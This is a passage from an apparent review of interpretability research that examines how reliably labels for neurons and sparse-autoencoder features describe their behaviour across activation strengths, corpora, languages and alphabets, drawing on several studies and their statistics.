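Better measures can give much lower scores. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers judge labels for units in image models, using inputs beyond the top examples. The best labelling method reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Some recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced labels that were too narrow.

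### Would a better measure have prevented the BERT illusion?

Oikarinen and colleagues offer a second explanation for the BERT result. They agree that the choice of corpus matters and that researchers should check labels on several corpora. But they also attribute the result to the use of top-activating sentences alone, which amounts to measuring only recall. If they are right, a researcher with a better measure could have discovered the problem using only the Quora data.

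For neuron 221, this is probably true. Every sentence has some activation on this neuron, so a good label has to explain differences among all 164,246 Quora sentences, not just the top ten. Suppose that questions about song meanings make up 0.5% of them, and that their average activation is two standard deviations above that of the other sentences. The correlation between the label and the activation is then about

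2 × √(0.005 × 0.995) = 0.14

The label would account for about 2% of the variation in the neuron's activations, which is too little to conclude that the neuron simply encodes song meanings.

However, the low score shows only that the label is incomplete. It can't show whether the part of the neuron's behavior that the label describes would hold in other corpora. If the neuron responded to song questions just as strongly in novels and encyclopedia articles, the correlation on Quora would still be 0.14.

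A label can also pass a full-range test on one corpus and fail it on another. Suppose a sparse unit fires only on song questions and on sentences that begin with a date. A sample from Quora has 1,000 song questions and 10 of the date sentences, while a sample from Wikipedia has 5 song questions and 2,000 date sentences. The label "song meanings" has perfect precision in both. On Quora its recall is 0.99 and its F1 is nearly 1, but on Wikipedia its recall is 0.002 and its F1 is 0.005. On the Quora sample, the label would score high on all five measures that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, because the sample has so few sentences that contradict it.

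*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* provides some evidence on how often this happens. Its test of word frequencies used the whole activation range, not just the top sentences. On Quora, 27.8% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Of those pairs, 23% to 29% showed the same trend in any given other corpus, and only about 6% showed it in all four. Chance would produce about half as many matches between two corpora, so some trends carried over, but most did not.

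A steady trend in the frequency of one word is much weaker than a good label, and a label with a high F1 might carry over to another corpus more often. But these results favour the corpus explanation for part of the illusion, since most of the patterns didn't become stable when examples beyond the top ones were included. A full-range measure would have shown that "song meanings" describes neuron 221 poorly, but discovering the dates would have required a second corpus.

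### The case for the scores

Top-and-random sampling is practical because it takes much less computation than sampling only at random. If a unit fires on one excerpt in 10,000, a researcher would need about 50,000 random excerpts to get five that activate it. At the roughly 1,000 input tokens per excerpt that Paulo and colleagues give for simulation, scoring that one unit would take more than 50 million tokens. Top-and-random sampling instead uses the top five excerpts, which are already available from the labelling step.

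Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that scoring labels on random excerpts is also misleading. SAE features are heavy-tailed, so a few very large activations account for much of their variation. A small random sample will usually miss these activations and should therefore underestimate the true correlation. Scores on random excerpts alone were much lower, but SAE features still scored higher than the other units tested, especially in early layers.

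This is a good defence of using the scores to compare methods, because if the bias affects two kinds of unit about equally, the kind with the higher average score may well be easier to label. It is a weaker defence of trusting any one label, because the top-activating half of the sample gives no information about false positives and the random half is too small to give much.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can keep the extra top examples and correct for them by weighting each excerpt by how common its kind is in the corpus. Weighting removes the bias, but it can't recover mistakes missing from the sample. In the example of a label that fits 1% of excerpts, 95% of samples with five random excerpts contain no mistakes. An easier remedy is to measure recall on texts that activate the unit and precision on texts written to fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

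OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a more limited claim than many readers might assume. The project's list of contributions credits Leo Gao, one of the researchers, with being the first to notice that the labels were too broad. OpenAI wanted models eventually to form, test and revise hypotheses, as a human researcher would.

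On this view, a label is a starting point for research. Huang and colleagues accept that the labels can help people explore hypotheses, and the labels' F1 of 0.56, against 0.00 for random labels, supports this. A list of high-scoring labels is much better than no list for someone looking for neurons that might respond to days of the week. They could test one of the labels with about 20 sentences that mention days and a search for other text that makes the neuron fire. The search would soon find the phrase "on Facebook".

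## What does a unit do outside its top examples?

Units often fire on text that their labels don't describe and fail to fire on text that they do. The audit of GPT-2 labels found both errors in neurons, and later studies measured them in SAE features. Firing outside the label is most common when a unit is only weakly active. Failures to fire are harder to notice, because a list of activating examples leaves out text that didn't activate the unit.

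### Labels fit strong activations best

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, checked the labels of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers collected about 1,000 activations of each feature, weak and strong, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fitted the text. The text consistently fitted the label when the activation was strong. The ratings fell as the activations got weaker, as they had for the "Arabic script" feature in Anthropic's earlier study.

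Nearly all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations were on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. Through-holes are somewhat like tunnels, but nobody would predict from the label that the feature responds to these instructions.

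The researchers chose these four features because their meanings were simple, so the ratings don't show how quickly the fit declines for a typical feature. A low rating could also mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoided the second problem by leaving out the labels. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and split each feature's activating texts into ten equal groups by activation strength. In each trial, they took four texts from one group and added a fifth text, the intruder, that did not activate the feature. A person or a language model then tried to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

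The researchers took the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest groups. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest group but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it was above 75% even in the weakest group.

Texts that weakly activate a feature therefore tend to have something in common. It may not be what the top examples share, though, because all four texts in a trial came from the same group. To compare groups, Paulo and Belrose ran a second test in which all five texts activated the feature but one came from a different group. When a weak text was mixed with four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. If most features detected one concept that was either present or absent, the groups would look alike and Llama would have been right about 20% of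 the time.

In the reverse test, where one strong text was hidden among four weak ones, Llama found it only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong text was the clearest example of what the weak ones had in common, and so looked the least out of place.

### Different concepts at different strengths

Haider and colleagues argue that each concept a neuron responds to has its own range of activations. If a concept's activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they assign it the range

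[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets how wide the range is. A neuron that they associate with business news follows the same pattern as the science and technology neuron described earlier. Articles near the bottom of its range mixed business with world news, and those near the top mixed it with technology, so someone who saw only the top articles might label the neuron "business software".

To test whether the ranges affect the model's behavior, the researchers suppressed a neuron's activations only when they fell within one concept's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing the neuron entirely (up to 14 in Llama).

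The concepts' ranges are not always distinct. With τ = 2, a range covers about 95% of a concept's activations, but two ranges overlap unless the concepts' mean activations are more than four standard deviations apart. The overlap was greatest in early layers and in neurons with no strong link to any of the concepts. Each text also belonged to just one of its dataset's 2 to 14 classes, such as sports or business, so the analysis could not find concepts outside those classes.

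Because top-activating examples can miss the weaker concepts, some newer methods give each unit several descriptions.

### Do weaker examples give better labels?

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from three kinds of activating examples: the strongest ones, random ones, and equal numbers from each of ten levels of activation. They scored the labels on texts from all ten levels. The table gives median scores for features of Gemma 2 9B.

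| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from top examples did slightly worse on fuzzing and detection. They were better at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature, but missed more of the texts that did, especially weakly activating ones. These differences were small compared with the variation between features, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores for top-example labels ran from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 made about as much difference as the choice of examples.

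Top-example labels did best on the embedding score, which measures how similar a label is to the texts. A short, specific label may resemble the texts more closely than a long, general one. Embedding scores also agreed with human ratings much less than fuzzing and detection scores did, so this result deserves less weight.

The choice of examples can matter much more for a single feature:

| Feature | Label from top examples | Label from the whole range |
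|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | A buffer that separates or protects things (detection 0.74) | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (0.93) |
| Layer 32 | Food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it (0.89) | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity (0.54) |

The first feature seems to respond to the letters "buff", which the top examples couldn't reveal because they were all about buffers. Half of the test texts activated the feature, so detection accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects. If the scorer rejected every non-activating text, a score of 0.74 would mean that it accepted only 48% of the activating ones.

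The second feature has the opposite problem. Its weaker examples obscured a pattern that was obvious in the top ones, and the explainer produced a description that would fit almost any English sentence. A label based on examples from the whole activation range can therefore be much better or much worse than one based on the top examples, and a researcher has to score both to tell which.

These scores give equal weight to texts from the weakest and strongest tenths. If weak activations are mostly noise, the comparison is unfair to labels written from top examples.

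### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little. They had found that setting activations below a threshold to zero could make features fit their labels better without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. They also noted that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

They listed several possible reasons for weak firing. A feature's strength might encode the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. In both cases, weak activations would carry information. But the autoencoder might also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong.

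A feature may also fire when its concept is absent because its direction overlaps with those of other features. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the model represents the first concept with strength 10 while the second concept is absent. The second feature then receives 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the autoencoder subtracts 2 before setting negative values to zero, the second feature fires with an activation of 1. Several moderately active features could together produce the same result.

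*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), a study of image models, argues that a neuron's lower activations matter too. In its ablation experiments, which removed activations and measured how the output changed, a neuron's highest activations accounted for only a very small share of its total effect. The inputs that produced lower activations were often very different from those that produced the highest ones.

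Both findings can be true because strong activations are rare. Suppose a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values become steadily rarer, and each activation's effect on the model is proportional to its size.

| Activations | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Strongest 1% | 6% |
| Next 49% | 79% |
| Weakest half | 15% |

Each activation in the top 1% has nearly six times the average effect, but together they contribute little of the total. Most of the effect comes from moderate activations, which are too strong to ignore but too weak to appear among the top examples. Real units may have other distributions, but the same reasoning applies if moderate activations greatly outnumber strong ones.

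There is better evidence for ignoring very weak activations. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. They gave GPT-2 a text and a paraphrase of it, and checked which of the original text's features were still active on the paraphrase. Features that had been closest to the cutoff were inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

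Whether a feature near the cutoff fires thus depends mostly on wording, and a label that leaves out such firings loses little. A reasonable goal would be a label that covers all but the weakest activations, not just the top examples, though the right threshold probably varies between units and nobody has established a standard one.

### Unexpected firing isn't always weak

Some units respond strongly to text that has nothing to do with their labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, wrote short passages to test features of Llama 3.1 8B that had machine-written labels from Neuronpedia. They found several mismatches:

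- A feature labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin".
- A feature for the word "Morocco" and related concepts fired on other words containing "mor".
- A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired strongly on a sentence about a photographer adjusting the camera for the perfect exposure.

The coffee feature seems to detect the letters "coff". To check that the model uses it this way, the researchers suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed, it used alternatives to the word, such as "casket".

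The corpus probably explains the label. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so it could easily fill all the top places even if both words activated the feature equally. A collection of ghost stories might have produced the label "coffins". The label "exposure to hazards" could also be a result of the corpus, and text from a photography forum might have led to a quite different label.

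Ronge and colleagues examined only a small number of features, some of which matched their labels well. Their examples prove that such errors exist but don't show how common they are.

### Silence on text that fits

Another coffee feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", had the opposite fault. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese passages. But in a paragraph about a barista at work, it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema", all of which a reader would expect from the label.

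Finding such gaps requires new text. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so the label "typos" would have been wrong, and it fired on division by zero, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow. The researchers settled on errors in code, but noted that they hadn't shown the feature responds to every kind of error.

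They found this kind of test hard to automate because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias. They also suspected that many features represent something more specific than their examples reveal. Such a feature would not activate on text chosen to fit its label, even if it perfectly detected the more specific thing it represents.

Tian and colleagues automated the test without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for new texts that shared the same traits and varied only in the ways the originals did. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts that activated it. Including a machine-written label in the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

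They tested 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but a good label score didn't guarantee it:

| Features with a label score of at least 0.9 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,347 |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 or less | 82 |
| Sensitivity of 0.2 or less | 23 |
| Sensitivity of 0 | 8 |

About 6% of the well-labelled features therefore failed to fire on at least half of the texts written to match their examples. Three of the eight zeros may have occurred because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before them. Ten texts is also a small sample, so a feature that fires on 20% of suitable texts would still score zero about one time in ten.

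To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad imitations, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

So the texts matched as far as people could see. The feature may follow a narrower rule that neither people nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, or it may detect an ordinary concept unreliably. A better label would help only if the feature follows a narrower rule. Either way, a researcher who relies on the current label to monitor a model will miss some cases.

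The 6% may understate the problem because the entry conditions described earlier excluded most of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. Rare features and those that depend on long context may be less reliable.

### How one feature can hide another

A feature may not fire on some text that fits its label. One known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose that an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Both should fire on a text about algebra. But training penalizes total activation, which the autoencoder can reduce by leaving the mathematics feature off.

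A small example shows the saving. Let m and a be directions of length 1, at right angles, for mathematics and for what is distinctive about algebra. A text about algebra gives the model the activations x = m + a. The autoencoder could represent x in two ways:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| One along m, one along a | m + a | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A single feature along m + a | m + a | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

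Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower training loss, so training favours it. The algebra feature absorbs the mathematics direction, and the mathematics feature stops activating on algebra. It still activates on geometry or statistics if those topics have no features of their own.

The top-activating examples of the mathematics feature would still all be about mathematics. An explainer would label it "mathematics", and the label would score well on recall, since everything that activates the feature is about mathematics. Nothing in the examples would suggest that algebra is missing, and an ordinary reader would be unlikely to guess the accurate label, "mathematics except algebra".

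Absorption comes from the autoencoder's training, not from the language model. The model may still represent algebra as mathematics, even though the feature people would use to find mathematics doesn't activate on algebra.

### Are larger autoencoders less reliable?

Larger autoencoders have more specific features, so absorption should be more common in them. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity declined with size in all seven types of autoencoder they tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large size. They didn't establish how much of the decline was due to absorption.

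Huang and colleagues got a different result when they trained autoencoders of three sizes on GPT-2, each with k set to 32, 64 or 128. They used paraphrases to measure sensitivity and reported it separately for features that fire rarely and those that fire often.

| Change to the autoencoder | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, rare features |
|---|---|---|
| More features in total | Lower sensitivity | Little change |
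| More features active at once | Slightly higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 with k = 32 to 0.497 with k = 128, while common features stayed highly reliable. The researchers' explanation for the fall is that with a larger k, the last features included have nearly the same scores as the first ones left out, so a slight change in wording can swap them.

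The two studies differ in too many ways to say which result is more general. Their autoencoders had very different sizes, and most of the evidence in Tian and colleagues' study comes from autoencoder types without a fixed cutoff rank. Testing a feature on a paraphrase also differs from testing it on a new text with similar traits. A feature that responds to one particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces that word, and Huang and colleagues' test would count this as a failure even though the feature was working correctly. The researchers acknowledge that some rare features may encode such details.

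Researchers recovered part of the lost sensitivity by adding a training objective that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in a paraphrase of that text. The change raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. Some of the features' failures to activate therefore result from how autoencoders are trained.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

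Karne tested whether features labeled with a topic or meaning still respond when the same content appears in another language or script. Serbian is unusually suitable for this because people write it in both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet. Belgrade, for example, is Београд in Cyrillic and Beograd in Latin. A simple program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin without changing any words, so a feature that tracks meaning should respond the same way to both versions.

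The test used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, covering news, travel and educational writing. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and each version had a paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes but 71% of the Serbian ones.

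Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each. The test then had three steps:

1. Find features that fire on both the original English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to meaning.
2. Look up each feature's label on Neuronpedia and keep only labels that describe content, such as "musical instruments", as opposed to grammar, spelling or a particular language.
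3. Check whether the feature also fires on other versions of the same sentence. Each failure is a miss.

The table gives the share of misses in the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
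| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed more than a third of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic version. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", missed only the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

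The difference between the alphabets is the strongest part of the result, because differences in meaning, translation or word choice can't explain it. In layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Layer 16 showed no clear difference. Labels from a different explainer gave almost the same ratio, and smaller Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern.

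Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites are thought to use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the text gets rarer. This evidence is indirect, because Karne did not vary the training data or examine what Gemma was trained on.

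These results show that a label's precision can also depend on the corpus. A new corpus changed the label for neuron 221 in BERT. But an explainer might label one of Karne's features "Olympic athletes" from either English or Serbian examples, since the feature fires on many Serbian sentences too. The label would stay the same, but its precision would be lower in Serbian.

### How far to trust the Serbian result

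The comparison with English exaggerates the gap. Karne chose features that fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so they were bound to miss less often on similar text. The English paraphrase had a particular advantage because Claude translated the Russian paraphrase from it. In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the English rate but only twice the Russian one. Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper limits. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither to choose the features.

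Recording only the last token is a more serious limitation. In most sentences, that token is probably the full stop. A feature for Olympic athletes could fire on the word "skier" in the Cyrillic sentence but be inactive on the last token, and the test would count this as a miss. Someone monitoring a model would normally look at every token, and might miss far fewer cases than this test recorded.

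A miss can also occur when the model processes the sentence correctly. A related feature may have fired instead, or the activation may have fallen just below the threshold under which the autoencoder sets activations to zero. In layer 31, about 12% of active features were within 10% of that threshold.

The sample was small and covered only three languages, two of them closely related. Templeton and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. But that was one carefully chosen feature with a distinctive subject, while Karne's results cover thousands of pairs of features and sentences, and many of the features have broad labels such as "travel" or "political leaders".

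Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. For example, a feature labelled "historical events" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in a medical centre.

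In the other 42% of cases, if the label was correct, the feature's silence in Serbian was expected, but its firing in English and Russian was not. The study did not run the same check on sentences that the features did not miss, so the true miss rate for text that fits the labels could be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

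## How much does the corpus matter for sparse autoencoder features?

van der Ben and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the BERT experiment on SAE features. They found that a feature's label and scores often change with the corpus. However, a new selection of examples from the same corpus changed some scores just as much, so the corpus itself may cause only part of the change.

### Three corpora that are easy to confuse

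A label for an SAE feature can depend on three collections of text:

- The training corpus is the text from which the autoencoder learns its features. A different training corpus produces different features.
- The reference corpus is the text that researchers search for top-activating examples. A different one can change the label, but the feature stays the same.
- The test corpus supplies the texts for scoring. A different one can change the score, but the label stays the same.

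Even specialists confuse the corpus used to train an autoencoder with the reference corpus used to label its features. Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of one autoencoder twice, using RedPajama-v2 and then the Pile, and found similar scores. They changed the reference corpus, but in their table they describe the comparison as a test of the "training dataset". Van der Ben and colleagues cite it as evidence that the choice of corpus matters less when training an autoencoder than when evaluating one. The comparison can't show this, because the autoencoder was the same throughout.

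### Four corpora and two models

van der Ben and colleagues studied Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. Their main autoencoders had 16,384 features for Pythia and 65,536 for Apertus, and both had learned from the Pile. The researchers compared four corpora:

- the Pile
- C4, a collection of cleaned web text
- Wikipedia
- computer code from GitHub

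The sample from each corpus was 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. For every feature and corpus, Gemini Flash wrote a label from the ten top-activating sequences and scored it on text from the same corpus. The reference corpus and the test corpus therefore changed together.

The comparison included only features that fired above a set threshold in all four corpora. This left 190 of the 258 Pythia features that fired in at least one corpus, and 189 of 264 for Apertus. The excluded features are the most specific to particular corpora, so the study may underestimate how much the corpus matters.

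### Steady averages, shifting rankings

For Pythia, the average scores changed little between corpora, apart from a lower simulation score on code:

| Corpus | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | 0.705 | 0.655 |
| C4 | 0.674 | 0.673 |
| Wikipedia | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| GitHub code | 0.567 | 0.688 |

The average score can change little between corpora even when the scores of individual features change a lot. If three features scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one corpus and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in another, the average would be 0.7 both times, but the feature that scored highest in the first corpus would score lowest in the second.

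The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) detects such changes. It compares how much features differ from one another with how much a single feature's score varies:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means every feature has the same score when the corpus changes, and an ICC of 0 means a feature's score in one corpus doesn't help predict its score in another. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near zero.

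The researchers also calculated the ICC when they changed other parts of the procedure. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
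| Wording of the label | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

For simulation on Pythia, only about 3% of the variation in scores across corpora reflects lasting differences between features. The bottom row shows a control in which the researchers reworded a label and tested it on the same texts. Simulation and detection scores barely changed, so the scoring model doesn't explain their instability across corpora. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording did, so their low ICC across corpora is weak evidence about the effect of the corpus.

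The ten highest-scoring features also changed with the corpus. When features were ranked by simulation score, the top tens from two corpora shared no more than the half a feature or so expected on average from unrelated rankings. When they were ranked by detection score, the top tens shared about two features on Pythia and four on Apertus. Rewording the labels kept about nine of the top ten by detection score the same.

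The researchers were mainly concerned that studies use these scores to compare types of autoencoder. They divided the variation in scores among corpus, draw, explainer, wording and autoencoder type. Autoencoder type accounted for at most 15% of the variation in any score, and usually for 3% or less.

### What happened to the labels

The study examined scores more thoroughly than labels, but its appendix lists the labels of a few features. The first two features below are from Pythia and the third is from Apertus. The numbers are simulation scores.

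| Corpus | Feature 3070 | Feature 7223 | Feature 63699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Descriptions of products, services or technical processes (0.81) | Species of bacteria, often in the context of infection (0.87) | Headings, titles or introductions (0.68) |
| C4 | Promotional or descriptive text for businesses (0.74) | Diseases, viruses and bacteria (0.88) | Physical properties of objects (0.77) |
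| Wikipedia | Disclosures, revelations or directives (0.44) | Diseases, infections and medical conditions (0.69) | Attribution of statements or beliefs (0.82) |
| GitHub code | Comments in assembly language (0.74) | Computer viruses (0.79) | Assembly code and its comments (0.82) |

The label for feature 7223 changed with the corpus, but its theme stayed the same. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broad concept of viruses or infection that includes computer viruses. If so, each corpus showed a different part of that concept.

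Feature 3070's score fell sharply when its label changed on Wikipedia, which would at least alert a careful researcher. The four labels for feature 63699 have nothing obvious in common, like those for neuron 221 in BERT, but they all have fairly high simulation scores, so the scores wouldn't alert a researcher to the problem. This is possible because each label only had to fit the corpus that produced it. A stricter test would score the Wikipedia label on code and the code label on Wikipedia, but the study doesn't report one.

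Assembly language, a low-level programming language, also appears in the code label of a fourth feature, so three of the four features in the appendix's corpus examples have a code label that includes it. These three features come from two different models and have little else in common, so the labels probably reflect the corpus as much as the features. The researchers shortened each text to 32 tokens, apparently keeping the beginning, and code files often begin with comments. A few unusual openings might therefore be the top-activating examples for many features, as questions about songs were on Quora.

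To measure how much labels changed overall, the researchers used a small language model to convert each label to a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between labels for the same feature:

| What changed | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| Draw of examples | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Wording only | 0.942 | 0.949 |

The researchers describe all these similarities as high, but even unrelated labels seem to score high on this scale. The labels of feature 63699 averaged 0.836, and those of the fourth feature averaged 0.814, although the researchers say that the fourth feature's labels share no obvious concept. The averages across corpora are not much higher. A typical label clearly changes more between corpora than between draws, and it may change a great deal, though it is hard to be sure without a figure for random pairs of labels.

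### Is it the corpus or the sample?

For the draw experiment, the researchers ranked the Pile sequences by activation, picked ten at random from the top 100, and used them to label and score the feature. They did this five times. A good label should not depend on which ten sequences were picked, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation scores was slightly below zero.

One Pythia feature got almost the same label in all five draws, describing algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the label barely changed, the variation must come from the texts used in the test.

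The average simulation scores reveal something odd about the draws:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The highest and lowest of the five averages are about 0.6 apart, and the draws rank in the same order for both models. If the researchers had chosen texts independently for each feature, luck would mostly cancel out over more than 150 features, and the averages would differ by only a few hundredths. Perhaps each draw used the same positions in the ranking for every feature, such as the 3rd, 17th and 40th. Some sets of positions would include a wider range of activations than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

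This shared shift lowers the ICC because it counts as variation within features. A rough correction using the published averages and spreads raises the simulation ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both values are still poor, so individual features do change rank between draws. But the negative values don't mean that rankings are less consistent than chance, contrary to what van der Ben and colleagues suggest.

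An ICC also depends on how different the features are from one another, so a lower ICC doesn't always mean that scores moved further. The published spreads allow a rough estimate of how far a feature's score typically moved:

| Score | Between corpora | Between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.35 |
| Detection | About 0.11 | About 0.05 |

A new draw from the same corpus lowered simulation scores about as much as a new corpus did. For detection, a new corpus changed scores about twice as much as a new draw. The detection test used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so changing the verdict on one text changes the score by 0.05. The typical score change was therefore equivalent to one changed verdict between draws and two between corpora.

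The detection result suggests that the corpus has an effect of its own, but the two experiments are hard to compare because the corpus experiment always used the top ten texts, while the draws came from the top 100. A better control would be to collect two separate samples of the Pile, label each feature from the top ten texts in each, and measure how much the labels and scores differ through sampling noise alone.

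The nearest substitute is the comparison between the Pile and C4. van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement between them and attribute it to noise, since both are general collections. This argument is partly convincing, but the Pile also contains code, books and academic papers, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in content. They also report that the top-ten lists for these two corpora overlapped at 0.68 times the rate expected by chance. That figure can't be for a single pair of lists, because the ratio would be 0 if they shared no features and about 2 if they shared one. It matches the average over all pairs of corpora for Pythia.

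Most of the changes in average score were about the same size, however similar the corpora were, which also suggests noise. The researchers had expected the largest changes between the least similar corpora, such as the Pile and GitHub code.

Small samples probably explain much of this noise. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, and 115 of the 258 Pythia features fired on fewer than ten of the 10,000 Pile sequences. For these features, the top examples included every sequence on which the feature fired. Another sample of the same corpus would contain different examples and could easily produce a different label.

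The study therefore shows that labels and scores from samples of this size are unreliable, and that labels vary more between corpora than within a single corpus. It doesn't show how much the corpus would matter with samples hundreds of times larger, like Neuronpedia's for Gemma 3.

### When the right label is known

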